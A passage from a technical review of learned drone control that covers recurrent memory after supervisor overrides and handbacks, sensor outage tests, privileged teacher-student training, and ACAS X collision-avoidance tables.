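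During those 40 steps, or 4 seconds, the drone flies 6 m and can turn through 240°.

Conrad and colleagues trained one policy with memory and one without. Both started with three other drones, and the simulator added more only when a policy succeeded in at least 75% of 50 flights. The memoryless policy's success rate levelled off at about 10%, so it never flew with more than three. The recurrent policy met the 75% threshold at every stage, up to ten other drones.

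The task makes memory unusually valuable. The missing destination alone could explain much of the gap, but a real drone would normally store its destination's coordinates and track its own movement with inertial sensors. A designer could also give the policy a stack of recent observations, but the stack would have to hold 41 of them to guarantee that it included the destination. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) explains that a stack captures only what falls within its fixed window.

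### Reading a recurrent network's memory

The recurrent policy uses a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Its memory consists of two lists of 64 numbers, the cell state c and the hidden state z. At each step the network computes three more lists, called gates, from the new observation and the old hidden state. Every number in a gate lies between 0 and 1. The update is

c(new) = f ⊙ c(old) + i ⊙ c̃

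z(new) = o ⊙ tanh(c(new))

where ⊙ again means multiplication number by number. The gate f sets how much of each old number remains, and i sets how much of the new content, c̃, the network adds. The gate o determines how much of the cell state reaches the hidden state, from which the policy chooses its command. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) notes that many recurrent networks share this pattern of rescaling the old memory and then adding to it. Small differences in f matter a great deal. If f stays at 0.98, 45% of a stored number remains after the 40 steps without a destination. At 0.9, only 1.5% remains.

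Training, rather than a designer, determines what each number in the hidden state represents. It changes the network only to increase the reward, and the numbers come to hold useful information in the process. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) found in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* that during training the hidden state becomes more closely related to the belief state for quantities that matter to the task, and less so for irrelevant ones. Networks whose hidden states contained more information about the belief also earned higher rewards.

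Conrad and colleagues used *linear probes* to examine the drone's memory. A linear probe multiplies each of the 64 hidden numbers by a fixed weight and adds the results to estimate one quantity, such as the distance to the nearest drone. They fitted the weights on 250 flights and tested them on 250 others. The score is 1 − e², where e is the root mean square error, measured in standard deviations of that quantity. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always outputs the average scores about 0.

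| Quantity | Probe score |
|---|---|
| The policy's next command | 0.91 |
| The drone's position now | 0.80–0.86 |
| Distance to the nearest drone now | 0.72 |
| Position and nearest distance 1 second ago | 0.72–0.84 |
| Position and nearest distance 3 seconds ago | 0.55–0.64 |
| Nearest distance 1 second ahead | 0.70 |
| Nearest distance 3 seconds ahead | 0.69 |

A score of 0.72 still leaves an error of about half a standard deviation. A high score also does not prove that the information came from memory. The current observation includes the distances to the edges of the square, which give the drone's position, and the drone was at most 1.5 m from that position a second earlier. Fitting the same probes to the current observation alone would show how much the memory adds.

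### The same flight with and without an override

Conrad and colleagues flew pairs of flights with the same random seed, which fixes the starting point, the destination and the movements of the other drones. The policy controlled the first flight throughout. In the second, a supervisor took over after 10 or 14 seconds and handed back control 1 or 2 seconds later. They flew 500 pairs for each combination of supervisor, takeover time and duration. The policy's training had included such overrides, in a share of flights that rose gradually to half.

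The *post-handback collision rate* is the share of pairs in which the overridden flight collides after the handback and the undisturbed flight does not collide at all. The *lost-success rate* is the share of pairs in which the overridden flight fails and the undisturbed one succeeds.

Both measures count changes in only one direction. Even a harmless disturbance changes which drones the aircraft meets later, so it turns some successes into failures and some failures into successes. Suppose a policy succeeds on 80% of flights, and an override redraws the outcome at random with the same 80% chance of success. Then 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, of the pairs are lost successes, even though the overall success rate hasn't changed. The lost-success rate therefore overstates the net harm.

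Conrad and colleagues also excluded every pair in which either flight had a collision during the override or within 15 steps (1.5 seconds) of the handback. They wanted to leave out collisions that happened because the supervisor flew poorly or handed back control too late to avoid them. This helps to isolate the policy's later behaviour, but it leaves out collisions in what may be the most dangerous period, which a safety case would have to count. It can also make a bad supervisor look better, because its worst handbacks are excluded from the results.

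### Moving the memory into an undisturbed flight

An override changes both the drone's position and the contents of its memory, and either change could cause a later collision. To isolate the effect of memory, Conrad and colleagues copied the memory from the overridden flight at the handback and put it into the matching undisturbed flight at the same moment, leaving the drone's position and current observation unchanged. With memory from 2-second overrides, the collision rate after the handback rose by 4.6%. Conrad and colleagues do not state whether this means percentage points or a relative increase, which would raise a rate of 15% only to 15.7%.

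The transplant shows that the contents of the memory can affect safety on their own, but not that the override damaged them. The transplanted memory came from a drone that had flown somewhere else, so it could accurately record that drone's position and destination and still mislead the policy in the undisturbed flight. A useful control would be to transplant memory from an uninterrupted flight that ended equally far away.

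After an override, the probes recovered less information from the memory, especially about past events and the policy's own commands. New observations had partly restored the information about current traffic. When Conrad and colleagues divided the flights into four groups by how much information was lost, the lost-success rate rose from 39% in the least affected group to 54% in the most affected. The association remained after they adjusted for the drone's displacement, its heading error and its distance from the nearest drone. The high rate in the least affected group suggests that memory accounts for only part of the harm.

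Conrad and colleagues also fed identical observations to the two versions of the memory after the handback. The difference between the two versions shrank steadily, but it shrank much less in actual flight. The researchers propose a feedback loop in which altered memory changes the commands, the commands change the flight path, and the new path produces observations that alter the memory again. This is plausible, though two drones in different places should have different memories even when both are working properly.

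### Who takes over, and for how long

The supervisors ranged from a planner with perfect information to a simulated attacker. The table gives approximate lost-success rates.

| Supervisor | How it steers | 1-second override | 2-second override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonistic | Away from the destination and towards the nearest drone, but avoids an immediate collision | 25% | 30% |
| Hold-heading | Straight on, like a drone that has lost its radio link | 18–20% | 23% |
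| Handcrafted | By simple rules, from the same observations as the policy | 18–20% | 23% |
| Max-separation | Away from the nearest drone's true position, ignoring the destination | 18% | 18% |
| Oracular | Towards the destination and clear of the drones' true positions | Lowest | Lowest |

The hold-heading supervisor, which flies straight on for 2 seconds, was about as harmful as the handcrafted avoidance rules. It was also the only supervisor in the table not used in the policy's training, which may have contributed to the harm.

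In another experiment, the lost-success rate was about 30% with four half-second overrides, 37% with two 1-second overrides, and 48% with a single 2-second override. Three 1-second overrides led to a rate of only 35%, although they totaled 3 seconds. The length of the longest unbroken override therefore predicted the harm better than the total time did. Conrad and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up in the memory until the policy flies again. Physical displacement could produce the same pattern, since a drone that turns at the full rate for 2 seconds ends up 120° off its heading, while shorter overrides let the policy correct its course in between.

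Harm also differed between the two experiments. A single 2-second override led to 48% lost successes in the second but at most 30% in the first, so only comparisons within one experiment are reliable.

### Clearing the memory makes matters worse

Conrad and colleagues tried resetting the policy's memory when it regained control, but the collision rate rose because the reset also erased useful information. In this task, the destination is missing 89% of the time, and the policy then waits about 2 seconds on average to receive it again. Freezing or blanking the observations during the override did not reliably help either.

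Engineers have long dealt with a simpler version of this problem. Many heating controllers contain an integrator, which stores a running sum of past differences between the desired and measured temperatures. If the sum keeps growing while the heating is off, the controller overshoots after the restart. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes one remedy, which stops the growth by feeding the difference between the requested and applied commands back into the integrator. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes a similar step, in which the engineer fills the controller's memory with recent measurements and the commands the operator applied before switching from manual to automatic control. Both remedies depend on knowing what the stored numbers mean, and nobody knows what values the 128 numbers in the drone's memory should have.

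### Three networks with information about the override

Conrad and colleagues instead gave the network the information it would need to correct itself. The ordinary observation already contained the drone's recent turns. They added the policy's last proposal and a flag that shows whether a supervisor replaced it. They then tried three ways of using these inputs:

- The *dual-feature* network processes the observation and the override information separately, then feeds both into one LSTM.
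- The *dual-memory* network has an LSTM for each and combines them only when it chooses a command.
- The *gated* network uses the override information to scale and shift each feature of the observation before it enters a single LSTM.

During an override, the reward depends on the supervisor's actions. The training method therefore does not directly credit or blame the policy's unused proposals for that reward, but it still updates the policy's memory at each step of the override.

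| | Standard recurrent network | Redesigned networks |
|---|---|---|
| Post-handback collision rate | 0.15 | 0.04–0.06 |
| Lost-success rate | 0.23 | 0.07–0.14 |

At best, the redesigned networks reduced collisions by about 74% and lost successes by about 69%. In normal flight, they succeeded at least as often as the standard network. Some of the improvement may come from better flying in general, because a policy that rarely fails is more likely to succeed again when a disturbance changes the course of a flight.

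In other designs, it is clearer what the memory represents. In *CMRL* (2026), a drone's LSTM learns to reconstruct current and earlier depth images, which encourages it to retain information about obstacles that have left the camera's view. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) separates the network's estimate from a measure of its uncertainty. A monitor could in principle use such a measure to delay returning control to the network until its memory has recovered.

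### Overrides in response to traffic

Scheduled overrides begin regardless of danger, unlike those of a real monitor, so Conrad and colleagues also let the max-separation supervisor take over when another drone came within 2 m. The supervisor returned control once all other drones were more than 3 m away, or after 6 seconds at most.

When the supervisor reacted only with a certain probability at each step, the standard network's lost-success rate was about 0.47, while the redesigned networks had rates of 0.24 to 0.38. When the supervisor always reacted, the rate was about 0.24 for the dual-feature network, 0.29 for the gated network and about 0.47 for the dual-memory network, which did little better than the standard one. Conrad and colleagues suggest that the dual-memory network's override information arrives too late to influence how it stores the traffic.

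These overrides could last three times as long as any in training. They would also be frequent, because with ten drones spread at random over the square, at least one would be within 2 m about 27% of the time. The supervisor ignores the destination, so some missions may have been lost only because it was in control for so long.

In a final trial, one person watched the simulated flights and intervened once in each, either to prevent a collision or to redirect the drone. Over 40 flights per network, the lost-success rate was about 0.65 for the standard network and 0.21 to 0.25 for the redesigned ones. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the operator chose when to intervene and how to steer, so the four networks did not face the same overrides.

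### From a small square to a city

The simulated world is so small that a delivery drone flying at 20 m/s would cross it in one second. The simulation also leaves out height, wind and realistic radio delays, and none of the other drones takes action to avoid a collision. If neighbouring drones ran copies of the same policy, an overridden drone would no longer behave like the others. The collision rates are therefore a poor guide to real flights, though the comparisons between networks may hold up better.

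Training is another source of uncertainty. Hundreds of paired flights measure one trained network fairly precisely, but training the same design again from a different random start could produce a better or worse one. The ranking of the three designs is therefore provisional, and Conrad and colleagues acknowledge that more training runs would make the results more robust.

A controller without memory may still fail after an override. Conrad and colleagues consider overrides irrelevant to memoryless collision avoidance because the controller can compute a new manoeuvre from the current traffic. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found a different weakness in real robot arms whose policies choose movements from current camera images and joint positions. When a safety filter steered an arm around an obstacle, it could push the arm into positions missing from the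 training data, and the policy then failed at its task. Making the training demonstrations more varied, without adding more of them, raised the rate of safe and successful completion from 0% to as much as 90%. A drone policy trained by reinforcement learning usually meets a wider range of situations during training, but an override can still take it beyond them.

### What a safety case has to add

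In traditional runtime assurance, the backup controller keeps control for good once it has taken over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, added two rules for returning control to the learned controller. One returns control when a short simulation of the learned controller shows that the monitor would not have to intervene again. The other returns it when the system is far enough from the monitor's limit. They argue that the choice of rule does not affect safety, because the monitor stays active and can take over again. However, they assume that both controllers have access to the full state.

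*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) presents computer-checked proofs for systems that return control to a learned controller. In one example, a drone moves sideways to avoid an oncoming aircraft, and the learned controller resumes once the two have passed each other by a set distance. The proof treats that controller as a black box, so it holds whatever the controller's memory contains. It requires accurate positions, a monitor that checks them often enough, and a backup manoeuvre that works.

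The handback experiments do not contradict these proofs, because in the scheduled tests no monitor remained to prevent a collision after the handback. If a monitor stays active and its assumptions hold, a policy disrupted by the handback leads to more overrides and failed deliveries rather than collisions. Over a city, those assumptions are probably least likely to hold when information is poor, which is also when a cautious monitor intervenes most.

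Unnecessary overrides then add risk. Suppose a monitor overrides 100 flights, 10 of which would otherwise have ended in a collision. At a post-handback collision rate of 0.15, the overrides create 15 new dangerous encounters. If the monitor resolves 99% of all dangerous encounters, the expected number of collisions is 0.25, compared with 0.10 from the original 10 alone. At a post-handback rate of 0.04, the expected number is 0.14. These rates come from a very crowded simulation, but they show why a safety case cannot treat each override as an isolated event.

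Guidance on runtime assurance covers part of this problem. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) describes an industry standard under which control may return when the aircraft re-enters its normal operating region. Its discussion of the switch focuses mainly on stability and *chattering*, or rapid switching back and forth. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) goes further in its recommendations for NASA. It says that a monitor must not compromise the correct behaviour of the function it monitors, and that the function must still be assured even with a monitor present. An override that leaves a policy unable to fly properly would violate the first recommendation even if every switch were smooth.

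A developer would therefore have to test the policy, its memory and the monitor together, with overrides that start and end as they would in service. The results should cover the first seconds after the handback and how often the monitor intervenes again. The look-ahead rule that Phan and colleagues propose could help if the simulation starts from the memory the policy has at that moment and includes errors in the traffic data.

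The observation filter that Zongo and Wei tested never takes control away from the policy, so there is no handback. With a recurrent policy, however, the filter's deliberately pessimistic positions would enter the memory and could still influence commands after accurate GPS returned.

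## Removing and interrupting a drone's own sensors

Even with no other aircraft nearby, a controller needs information about its own aircraft's motion and what lies ahead. Inertial sensors and cameras provide much of it. Researchers test how much a policy depends on these sensors by removing them or interrupting them.

In a retraining test, researchers train a new policy without one of the sensors. The result indicates whether the remaining sensors provide enough information for the task, which a designer needs to know before leaving that sensor off the aircraft. In a cut-off test, researchers train a policy with the sensor and then interrupt the sensor during flight, as a real failure would.

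A policy trained with a sensor can fail the cut-off test even if a policy retrained without that sensor flies well, because the first policy never learned to fly without it. The result also depends on what the network receives in place of the missing data. If the software replaces a missing speed reading with zero, for example, the network gets the same speed input as in a perfect hover. Failing the retraining test is a worse sign, because if a policy can't learn the task without a sensor, a policy that loses the sensor in mid-flight probably can't perform the task for long either.

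*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives an example of such a failure. A simulated vehicle crosses a hot plate, but an ordinary camera shows it as burnt only after it has left the plate. A safety controller trained with that camera alone detects the damage too late. When the training also includes an infrared camera, the controller speeds up to leave the hot area before the vehicle overheats.

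Few studies test realistic sensor outages. *MEMBOT* (2025) notes that few focus mainly on sensor dropout, and that most test noise rather than lasting outages.

### Keeping a target in view

In *Learning to Fly*, Jamwal and Chebrolu (2026) ran a retraining test on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The drone must keep a stationary target in the centre of its camera image and hold a set distance from it. The policy receives 12 numbers. Nine describe the drone's own motion: its velocity, rotation rate and the direction of gravity relative to its body, which gives its tilt. The other three are the target's horizontal and vertical offsets in the image and its distance, or depth. The policy directly commands the thrust and the turning forces, so no conventional autopilot keeps the drone upright.

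The table gives averages over five runs of 200 flights. A flight survives if it reaches the time limit, and the centring error is given as a fraction of the image size.

| Inputs | Survival | Centring error | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 numbers | 97.1% | 0.023 | 0.98 |
| No depth | 98.7% | 0.018 | 0.80 |
| No own motion | 4.4% | 0.265 | 0.80 |
| Own motion only | 100% | 0.265 | 0.85 |

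Without measurements of its own motion, the drone almost always crashed. The target moves down in the image both when the drone climbs and when its nose tips up. These movements need different corrections, but the policy can't tell them apart using the target's position in a single image, and it receives no earlier images.

The policy without depth kept the target within the tracking limits in 53% of time steps, compared with 47% for the full policy, although the difference could be due to chance. The depth errors suggest that the full policy had not learned to use depth, since it held its distance no better than a policy that couldn't see the target. Depth was more useful to the conventional controllers in the same study. When the target moved in a spiral, the controller that used depth stayed within the limits in 68% of time steps, compared with 52% for the one without it. However, the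 controller with depth also crashed more often.

Losing data on its own motion harms a drone's performance less when another sensor provides some of the same information. The drone in *Approximate Imitation Learning for Event-based Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments* (2026) uses an event camera, which records changes in brightness at very high speed. Its success rate fell from 100% with full own-motion data to 80% without forward and sideways velocity, 70% without any velocity and 50% without any own-motion data. Removing only the rotation rate did not change the success rate, because the camera can detect rotation. But a single camera can't measure absolute speed, because a small movement near an object looks like a large movement far from it.

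### Noisy and missing images

Jamwal and Chebrolu also disturbed the target data in flight without retraining the policies. In one test they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the target's offsets and depth. An offset of 0.2 is a fifth of the image, almost nine times the full policy's normal centring error. In another test, the target data had a 20% chance of being lost at each time step.

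One study compared two learned policies with two conventional controllers. One learned policy trained on the full range of target positions from the start, while the other began with easy positions.

| Controller | Reward with noise | Survival with noise | Reward with lost images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, full range from the start | −27% | 97.3% | +1.8% |
| Learned, easy positions first | −25% | 97.2% | +0.4% |
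| Conventional, no depth | −37% | 86.7% | +0.5% |
| Conventional, with depth | −39% | 85.1% | −0.2% |

The percentages for reward exaggerate the learned policies' advantage, because the conventional controllers started from higher scores. If their scores without noise were the same as in the study's stationary-target test, all four ended up with similar rewards, between about 62 and 65. The difference in survival is more important, but the conventional controllers estimate the target's speed by subtracting consecutive observations, which amplifies noise. Engineers normally smooth such signals, and the study describes no smoothing filter, so a fairer comparison would include one.

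Losing images had almost no effect, probably because most gaps are short when 20% of images are lost independently. Jamwal and Chebrolu also did not interrupt the drone's measurements of its own motion in flight, although the retraining test had shown them to be essential.

### Blackouts that last for seconds

*Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages* (Zhang and Jiao, 2026) simulates much longer interruptions. A 30.6-gram drone flies in a circle of 1 m radius at 0.19 m/s. It determines its position from two cameras and inertial sensors, and has no satellite receiver, barometer or rangefinder. Without images, its position error grows to about 8 cm after 4 seconds and 25 to 30 cm after 7 seconds.

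Some blackouts are timed and end after 8 seconds wherever the drone is. Others, called dark zones, cover a 1.35 m stretch of the route and end only when the drone leaves it. The drone can't tell them apart at the start, but it needs to wait out a timed blackout and fly out of a dark zone. A conventional controller that hovered and waited completed 93 of 96 flights with a timed blackout and none of 96 with a dark zone.

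Zhang and Jiao's recovery software tests which kind of blackout it is:

1. After 0.15 seconds without a usable image, it begins the recovery and brakes the drone smoothly.
2. It flies the drone back along its recorded path for about half a metre.
3. If images return on the way back, it treats the blackout as a dark zone. The drone stops, settles and rejoins the route, then flies straight through the next time it loses vision.
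4. If images don't return, the drone hovers. It rejoins the route when they do, or continues blind after 6 seconds.
5. If the drone has been blind for more than 12 seconds, the software abandons the recovery.

Half a metre is enough because the drone usually stops about 20 cm inside the dark zone. Zhang and Jiao acknowledge that the test can give the wrong answer if a timed blackout ends while the drone is backing up.

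The software changes the route the controller follows, but the controller keeps flying the drone, so control never has to be handed back. Zhang and Jiao added the software, without retraining, to two learned controllers, SimpleFlight and DATT-L1, and to MPPI, a conventional controller that simulates thousands of possible command sequences and combines the best. A flight counted as completed if it made enough progress, ended within 30 cm of the route and had a position error below 15 cm. The table gives completed flights out of 96 before and after adding the software, and serious failures, such as losing control or straying too far, out of 192.

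| Controller | Timed blackout | Dark zone | Serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | 70 → 92 | 69 → 70 | 13 → 7 |
| MPPI, with map | 70 → 93 | 69 → 85 | 13 → 1 |
| SimpleFlight | 66 → 94 | 78 → 83 | 16 → 4 |
| DATT-L1 | 57 → 78 | 67 → 67 | 5 → 0 |

Most of the benefit came in timed blackouts, where hovering works just as well. In dark zones, the software without a map did little better than a controller that kept flying blind. The software's advantage is that it can handle both kinds of blackout without being told the type in advance.

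Stopping helped because the returning images showed familiar surfaces, which the position software could match to earlier images to remove all but 2–8% of the error. The drift grew at almost the same rate whether the drone stopped or flew on, but on the far side of a dark zone everything was new, so much more of the error could remain. The optional map, which the drone builds before the blackout, corrects such errors. In 20 flights where the position was poor after the dark zone, it raised the number with an acceptable final position from 4 to 18. It could also make a good position worse, but in the recorded flights this happened only when the existing error was below about 3.3 cm.

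The recovery put drones 9 to 14 seconds behind schedule in a 32-second flight. MPPI with the map typically lost 12.7 seconds in an 8-second blackout. The delay was longer than the blackout because the drone also had to settle and rejoin the route. Backing up without vision also risks a collision if something has moved into the space behind the drone. The simulation contained no obstacles, so it did not test this risk.

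Zhang and Jiao also used machine learning to train versions of the recovery logic. The learned versions completed 93 or 94 of 96 validation flights, compared with 95 for the hand-written rules. Learning could add little because the logic had so few possible responses.

### Learning from a teacher that sees everything

Training can also prepare a policy for limited sensing by using information unavailable in flight. In *privileged training*, a teacher with complete information about the simulated world helps train a student that receives only realistic sensor data and later flies without the teacher.

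Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *PILOT* to fly drones among stationary obstacles. The teacher is a conventional planner that has the position of every obstacle. At each step it searches for a path that approaches the goal without much acceleration and stays at least 0.75 m from the obstacles where possible. The path is a series of smooth curves, each defined by a few control points. Each curve stays within the area enclosed by its points, so limits on the points also limit the path.

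The student receives the ten latest images from a forward-facing depth camera, along with the drone's velocities and the direction of the goal. It learns to output the same control points as the teacher. For a difference of x between the student's number and the teacher's, the training penalty is

0.5x² if |x| ≤ 1, and |x| − 0.5 otherwise

so large errors do not dominate the training. Further penalties apply when the student's path exceeds the drone's speed or acceleration limits or passes too close to an obstacle. They exist only during training, so they encourage safe paths but do not guarantee them in flight.

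The teacher succeeded in every simulated flight. The table compares the success rate of PILOT with those of a version that received only the latest image, the conventional EGO-Planner, and NavRL, a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Each rate comes from 100 flights.

| Obstacles | PILOT | Latest image only | EGO-Planner | NavRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Moderate | 100% | 93% | 79% | 95% |
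| Dense | 96% | 82% | 78% | 63% |
| Tilted cylinders | 91% | 83% | 74% | 95% |
| Cubes | 97% | 93% | 88% | 97% |
| Narrow gaps | 83% | 0% | 100% | 81% |

Image history was essential in the narrow gaps, probably because a gap's frame leaves the camera's view before the drone has passed through it. With dense obstacles, the success rate rose from 86% with five images to 96% with ten, then fell to 89% with fifteen. NavRL did worst in the sparse arena because it measures distances along rays 10° apart, and thin, isolated obstacles could fall between them.

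PILOT also succeeded in 98–100% of simulated flights with a fixed-wing aircraft, which has to keep moving at 8 to 12 m/s. Zhang and colleagues then tested the quadrotor policy on a real drone, without further training, at one indoor and two outdoor sites. The drone reached a goal 6.5 m away indoors and flew about 15 m through woodland, using only onboard sensors. These flights show that the policy can transfer to a real drone, but not how reliably, because they report no success rate.

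A student can't copy decisions that depend on information its sensors don't provide. Suppose the teacher passes an obstacle on the left when a hidden wall stands to the right, and on the right when the wall stands to the left. If the student's images look the same in both cases, training pushes it towards the average of the two paths, which leads straight into the obstacle. The teacher also doesn't need to slow down at a blind corner, because its input includes what is behind the corner. The student therefore gets no examples of the caution that a drone with limited sensing needs.

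Another form of privileged training gives the extra information only to the critic, which is not used in flight. The policy learns from its own attempts instead of copying a teacher's path, so it can learn to be cautious. Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (*Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) used this method to train a fallen drone to take off from any position, even upside down, and hover. The drone carries inertial sensors, a downward-facing camera that measures motion, and a distance sensor. The camera and distance sensor can stop giving valid readings while the drone turns over.

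The simulator made the motion readings drop out more often at high speed. The policy received a flag for each sensor showing whether its reading was valid, so it could distinguish a missing reading from a true zero. In simulation, the policy succeeded in 95.04% of 5,000 attempts. When the critic received only the same sensor data as the policy, success fell to 7.00%. That version also used a different critic network, but this alone can't explain the fall, since a similar recurrent critic with full information reached 89.32%.

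On the real drone, the policy recovered in all 10 attempts in calm conditions, 8 of 10 in wind and 8 of 10 with added weight. These flights are better evidence about unreliable sensors than most simulations, because the drone had to cope with its own sensors' failures. But Zhao and colleagues did not compare the policy with one trained without dropouts or validity flags, so it is unknown how much those features helped.

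### A team that flew better with less information

Giving a policy more information in flight can make it more fragile. In *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Matoses Gimenez and colleagues (2025) trained three drones to carry a 1.4 kg load on 1 m cables. In the main version, each drone receives its own state, the load's position and orientation, and the target, but no information about the other drones. In a fully informed version, each drone also receives the other drones' states. Both versions learned the task about equally well.

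Zeng and colleagues then switched off one drone in flight, leaving it hanging beneath the load while the other two tried to continue. The fully informed policy oscillated strongly, and the failed drone repeatedly hit the ground. After new movement commands, this policy's average position error was 1.50 m, compared with 0.67 m for the policy without partner data. The 1.50 m error probably comes from simulation, where the researchers compared different sets of inputs for safety. The policy without partner data also flew on real drones, where the remaining two regained control of the load, except for its rotation about the line between their cables.

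The difference comes from training, when all three drones worked and their positions helped predict how the load would move. The fully informed policy learned to respond to those positions, but its training never included a drone hanging under the load. Suppose a policy's upward acceleration includes 1.0 times the load's height error and 0.5 times a partner's distance from its usual height, both in metres. If the load is 0.3 m too low and the partner is within 0.2 m of its usual height, the partner contributes at most 0.1 m/s², less than the load's 0.3 m/s². If the partner fails and hangs 2 m below its usual height, its contribution rises to 1 m/s², more than three times the load's. A policy that responds only to the load would still receive a familiar input and make a sensible correction.

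In principle, a policy can avoid this problem by learning to ignore the extra information. The fully informed policy might have done so if its training had included failed partners, but Zeng and colleagues did not test this. Their less-informed policy also depended heavily on a single motion-capture system, shared by all the drones, that measured the load's position 100 times a second. An error in that system would have affected every drone at once.

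### From small drones to air taxis

Passenger aircraft normally carry several copies of their essential sensors, so losing one inertial unit should not leave the controller without data on the aircraft's own motion. The fall in survival from 97.1% to 4.4% is therefore a poor estimate of what a single failure would do to an air taxi, especially one with a conventional autopilot beneath the learned policy.

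Duplicate sensors help less when one cause can disable them all. If three inertial units each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight, and they fail independently, the chance of losing all three is 1 in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all three, the chance is about 1 in a million. Fog can blind every camera on an aircraft, and jamming can block every GNSS receiver, so camera and GNSS outages are more relevant to air taxis than the complete loss of inertial data. Redundant sensors can also disagree, and none of these experiments tested how a learned controller responds when they do.

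Recovery from camera blackouts depends heavily on speed. An air taxi at 110 knots that brakes at 1 m/s² needs about 1.6 km to stop, so it can't pause and back up as the small drone did. It also has less need to do so in cruise, where a 30 cm error is tiny compared with the distance to other aircraft. The same error matters much more in the last few metres before landing, when the aircraft is slow enough to hover, although hovering uses a lot of energy.

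The closest recent test on an air-taxi model also studies landing. *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes* (2026) combines NASA's Generic Urban Air Mobility vehicle model with a photorealistic simulator to study landing by camera. The simulator can vary the weather, lighting and landing site, so it suits tests of poor images, but these are different from cutting off a sensor in flight. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) uses the same vehicle model with a conventional adaptive controller. The controller compares the aircraft's current position and velocity with their targets, so it also needs good estimates of both.

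## How conventional methods handle the same uncertainty: ACAS X and contingency planning

Airliners have carried automatic collision avoidance systems for decades, and the designers of these systems also have to allow for noisy position measurements and aircraft that behave unexpectedly. The newest generation, Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), looks up its decisions in a table calculated in advance from a probability model. It has versions for drones and helicopters, which makes it the main conventional alternative to a learned policy for last-second avoidance. For slower decisions, such as where to divert with a weak battery, the usual alternative is a set of hand-written rules.

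### From rules to a table of costs

Large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry the older Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and projects their paths forward in straight lines. If another aircraft would soon pass too close, TCAS instructs the pilot to climb or descend. It chooses the direction by assuming that the pilot will respond after 5 seconds with an acceleration of 0.25 g.

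Pilots don't always follow TCAS instructions. In 2002, two airliners collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a TCAS instruction to descend and the other followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, despite a TCAS instruction to climb. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, argue that reversing the first crew's TCAS instruction would have prevented the collision. Engineers later added a rule for this case, but TCAS could still fail if pilots respond in other unexpected ways.

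ACAS X replaces the rules with an optimisation. Its designers specify how likely aircraft and pilots are to behave in various ways, and how bad each outcome is. A computer then works out the best instruction for every situation in the model.

### Calculating the table backwards

The model is a Markov decision process, which reinforcement learning also uses. It has up to 10 million states, which describe the aircraft's positions and speeds. The actions are the possible instructions to the pilot, including no instruction. There is a large penalty for a near mid-air collision (NMAC), a small one for an alert, and an extra one for reversing or strengthening an instruction.

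Unlike in reinforcement learning, the designers supply the probability of each next state, so the computer can calculate the best action instead of finding it by trial and error. This method, *dynamic programming*, starts at the moment of a potential collision and works backwards.

In a toy version, an aircraft's height relative to another changes in whole levels. At each step without an alert, it has a 50% chance of staying the same and a 25% chance each of rising or falling one level. With a climb instruction, it has an 80% chance of rising one level, a 10% chance of rising two and a 10% chance of staying the same. An NMAC carries a penalty of 1, and each step with an alert carries a penalty of 0.05.

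1. At the moment of potential collision, the cost is 1 if the aircraft are at the same level and 0 otherwise.
2. One step earlier, at the same level, doing nothing costs 0.50, the probability of an NMAC. Climbing costs 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, so the table stores 0.15.
3. One level above the other aircraft, doing nothing costs 0.25 and climbing costs 0.05. Two levels above, doing nothing costs 0.
4. Two steps before the potential collision, the computer uses the costs it has just stored. At the same level, doing nothing costs 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.100. Climbing costs 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.105.
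5. The computer repeats the calculation for every height and every earlier step.

| Steps left | Height relative to the other aircraft | No alert | Climb | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same level | 0.50 | 0.15 | Climb or descend |
| 1 | One level above | 0.25 | 0.05 | Climb |
| 2 | Same level | 0.100 | 0.105 | Wait |
| 2 | One level above | 0.063 | 0.055 | Climb |

With two steps left, an aircraft at the same level as the other should wait, but one slightly above should climb at once. Waiting may show whether the aircraft will end up above or below the other, and perhaps that no alert is necessary. The real optimisation produced the same kind of delay, which surprised many engineers who had worked on TCAS for years.

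Kochenderfer and colleagues calculated the full 300 MB table in about 10 minutes on a desktop computer. Later improvements require loading a new table but no change to the software that reads it.

### Looking up an action when the position is uncertain

Every second in flight, ACAS X updates a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state, using new measurements and models of aircraft motion and sensor error. It then weights the costs in the table by these probabilities and picks the action with the lowest average cost.

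In the toy example, suppose one step remains and the sensor places the aircraft two levels above the other. If that reading were certain, no alert would be necessary. If there is a 10% chance that the aircraft is only one level above, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, compared with 0.05 for climbing, so the system should still wait. At 40%, the expected cost of doing nothing rises to 0.10, so the system should issue a climb instruction.

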